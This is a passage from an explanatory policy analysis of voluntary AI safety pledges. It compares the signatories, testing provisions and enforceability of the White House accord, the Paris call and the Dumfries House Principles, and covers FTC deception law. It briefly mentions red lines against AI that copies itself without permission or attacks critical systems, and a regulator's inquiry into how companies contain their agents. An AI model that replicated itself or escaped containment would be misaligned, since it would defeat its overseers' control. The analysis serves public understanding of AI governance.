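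The declaration is open to new signatures, so the three countries may have joined overnight. But the nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight others whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, so the Dutch government may have listed participants as signatories. The wording also differs, since the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities and the Canadian text does not.

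These discrepancies are small, but a norm works as a focal point only if companies know what it is and who has accepted it. A designated body would normally keep one official text and one dated list of signatories.

Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, so the US government presumably chose not to sign. Al Bayan reports that no official EU representative took part, although the EU has the most relevant law. BetaKit doubts that the commitments can achieve much without the two leading AI powers.

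### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House, a mansion in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions that produced the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence.

The ten principles are mostly about values. They call for AI to serve people and the environment and to be safe, honest and transparent by design, with its benefits and burdens shared fairly. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they also call AI an essential engine of human progress and describe prudence at the frontier as common sense. Others are more specific, requiring that people make the decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care or liberty, and that they do more than approve what a machine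 has decided.

The document also names red lines, including AI that helps make biological weapons, copies itself without permission or attacks critical systems. But it says these should require international agreement, so developers do not currently promise to stop at them. Britain may seek such an agreement. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

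Ditchley names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of them signatories. Freedom Bunker reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. It also reports that royal sources treated attendance at the launch as a sign of support. Freedom Bunker's account is more specific, so "supporters" is probably a safer word than "signatories".

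The principles have no reporting requirement, and the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. They may still be useful. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics could later quote them back at the companies. That would work for a clear principle, such as the one on decisions to kill, but it would be almost impossible to show that a company had violated "prudence".

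### Who accepted what

| Company | White House accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
| Google | Signed | Did not sign | Contributed |
| Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign | Contributed |
| Meta | Signed | Did not sign | Not named |
| xAI | Signed | Did not sign | Not named |
| Microsoft | Attended only | Signed | Contributed |
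| Amazon | Founder attended only | Did not sign | Contributed |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed | Not named |
| Cohere | Did not sign | Signed | Not named |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not named |

Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI backed all three texts. The three Chinese developers backed none, as far as the published lists show.

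| Practice | White House accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Monitoring during training and deployment | Common framework, still to be written | Safety by design |
| Outside checks | Auditor or evaluator of the company's controls | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | No stated procedure |
| Internal oversight | Internal team and board committee | Clear governance with independent oversight | Human accountability |
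| Incident reports | To the company's own board | Shared between companies and governments | No reporting requirement |
| Published results | No stated duty | Risks and non-sensitive findings | Transparency in general |
| Deadlines | December 2026 and January 2027 | None | None |

### One norm or a choice of three

The White House accord and the Paris call both say that someone outside a company should examine its safety work. Six of the nine developers in the index have accepted at least one of these texts, so a developer that refused all outside checks would now look unusual among its American and European rivals.

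The two texts agree less than they seem to because they call for outside review of different things. The accord's auditor assesses the company's controls, while the Paris call refers to evaluating models. A company could hire an auditor to read its procedures without examining any model, then describe this as independent safety evaluation.

This ambiguity can keep a developer from testing even if it trusts its rivals to keep their word. Suppose developer A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that developer B will honour its pledge. If the pledge clearly means full testing before release, that chance is above the two-thirds threshold in Test or Rush, so A tests too. But if the pledge also allows a quick review of documents, and A thinks a company keeping its word would choose full testing only 60 per cent of the time, the chance that B tests falls to 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.6). That is below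 the threshold, so A rushes, and may do only the quick review it feared from B, even though B has not lied.

The first table somewhat supports the worry that companies choose the least demanding text. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, which contains little about public disclosure, but not the Paris call, which sets a higher standard for it. Yet Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris call but not the accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Politics could explain much of this pattern. An American company might avoid a declaration that its own government did not sign, and a French company had little reason to sign a White House accord.

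The accord has deadlines, and the Paris call includes a promise to publish results in a common format. The six accord signatories could easily combine these strengths by agreeing, at one of their regular meetings, that their auditors will publish findings in that format, beginning with the first board review. Google and Meta would not have to sign the Paris call to do this. So far nobody has announced such a link, and the companies can answer questions about one text by pointing to another.

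### A first step or a substitute for law

Supporters mostly defend the pledges as a beginning. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Hassabis praised the Dumfries House Principles for looking beyond regulation to the values people want to live by.

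A practical argument for starting with pledges is that they can be amended much faster than laws. Six companies could sign a page at once and then add deadlines two months later. Congress had not passed a safety law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete.

Robinson says the accord is "no substitute for hard law" and gives companies a great deal of freedom. His complaint about the speed of new models also applies to legislation, since a detailed law might be out of date by the time it took effect, though one that set only procedures would go out of date more slowly. In September, a departing Anthropic engineer had gone further and called for a pause in development, which none of the three texts requires.

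Sarah Myers West, a former Federal Trade Commission adviser who now helps run the AI Now Institute, argues that self-regulation has consistently failed and points out that the 2023 White House commitments contained more specific guidelines on testing and transparency than the new accord. "Consistently" is too strong, given how well companies kept their 2023 promise to label AI-generated content. Her criticism is much more accurate on testing, which matters most here.

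Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worries that companies can pressure both in-house and outside evaluators. The accord's independent board committee might protect an evaluator from managers, but it would not help much if the same few people controlled both the board and the company. Assigning auditors at random or paying them from a common fund would be a more convincing safeguard.

AI Central objects, much as SAFA's critics do, that the accord could later become law in a form that suits its signatories. The signatories already have safety teams and board committees, which smaller rivals would have to pay for. Lawmakers could limit this risk by exempting small companies, as California's SB 53 does.

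### When a broken pledge becomes a deceptive claim

A voluntary pledge can have legal consequences in the United States. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's usual test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The commission does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state consumer laws, many of which also let customers sue.

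The FTC has long applied this rule to companies' privacy promises. It accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it, and the company accepted a binding order in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. No law had forced Facebook to make its original promises, but once it had made them to customers, the FTC could act when the company broke them.

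An AI developer could get into similar trouble in January 2027. Suppose it announces that "an independent auditor monitors the safety of our models", and a hospital chooses its product partly for that reason. If the auditor has only read the company's policies, the announcement may be deceptive even though the accord is voluntary. The December deadlines matter because they encourage companies to announce that they have hired an auditor or set standards. Such statements of fact are much easier to prove false than a promise that a company "should" or "will aim to" do something.

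The law has several limits. An enforcer must connect the claim to customers' decisions, which would be difficult if a company made its promise only to officials and no customer relied on it. A company that honestly intends to keep a promise and later withdraws it openly is also much harder to accuse of deception. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause in a public document that explained why. The law also protects only customers, and only from false claims, so a company that admits it skipped a test has not deceived anyone, even if its model is dangerous to other people.

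Penalties can also come late. A first case under Section 5 often ends in an order to stop, and the large fines come if the company breaks that order. Seven years passed between Facebook's order and its fine, and a frontier developer could release many generations of models in that time.

Enforcement also depends on the government's willingness to act. Duball notes that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The FTC is still investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and AI Central reports that the investigation covers how they disclose incidents and contain their agents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", which aims to keep the United States dominant in AI. He may therefore know more than most regulators about what the companies promised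 but be less free to embarrass them.

The threat of a deception case can also weaken pledges. A developer's lawyer will advise it to write "should" instead of "will", avoid dates and prefer general principles to specific milestones. A company that signs nothing runs the least risk. SB 53 reduces this problem because the large developers it covers must publish a framework, so they cannot avoid liability just by staying silent. A federal law requiring each developer to publish its auditor's name, access and main findings would do the same for the accord.
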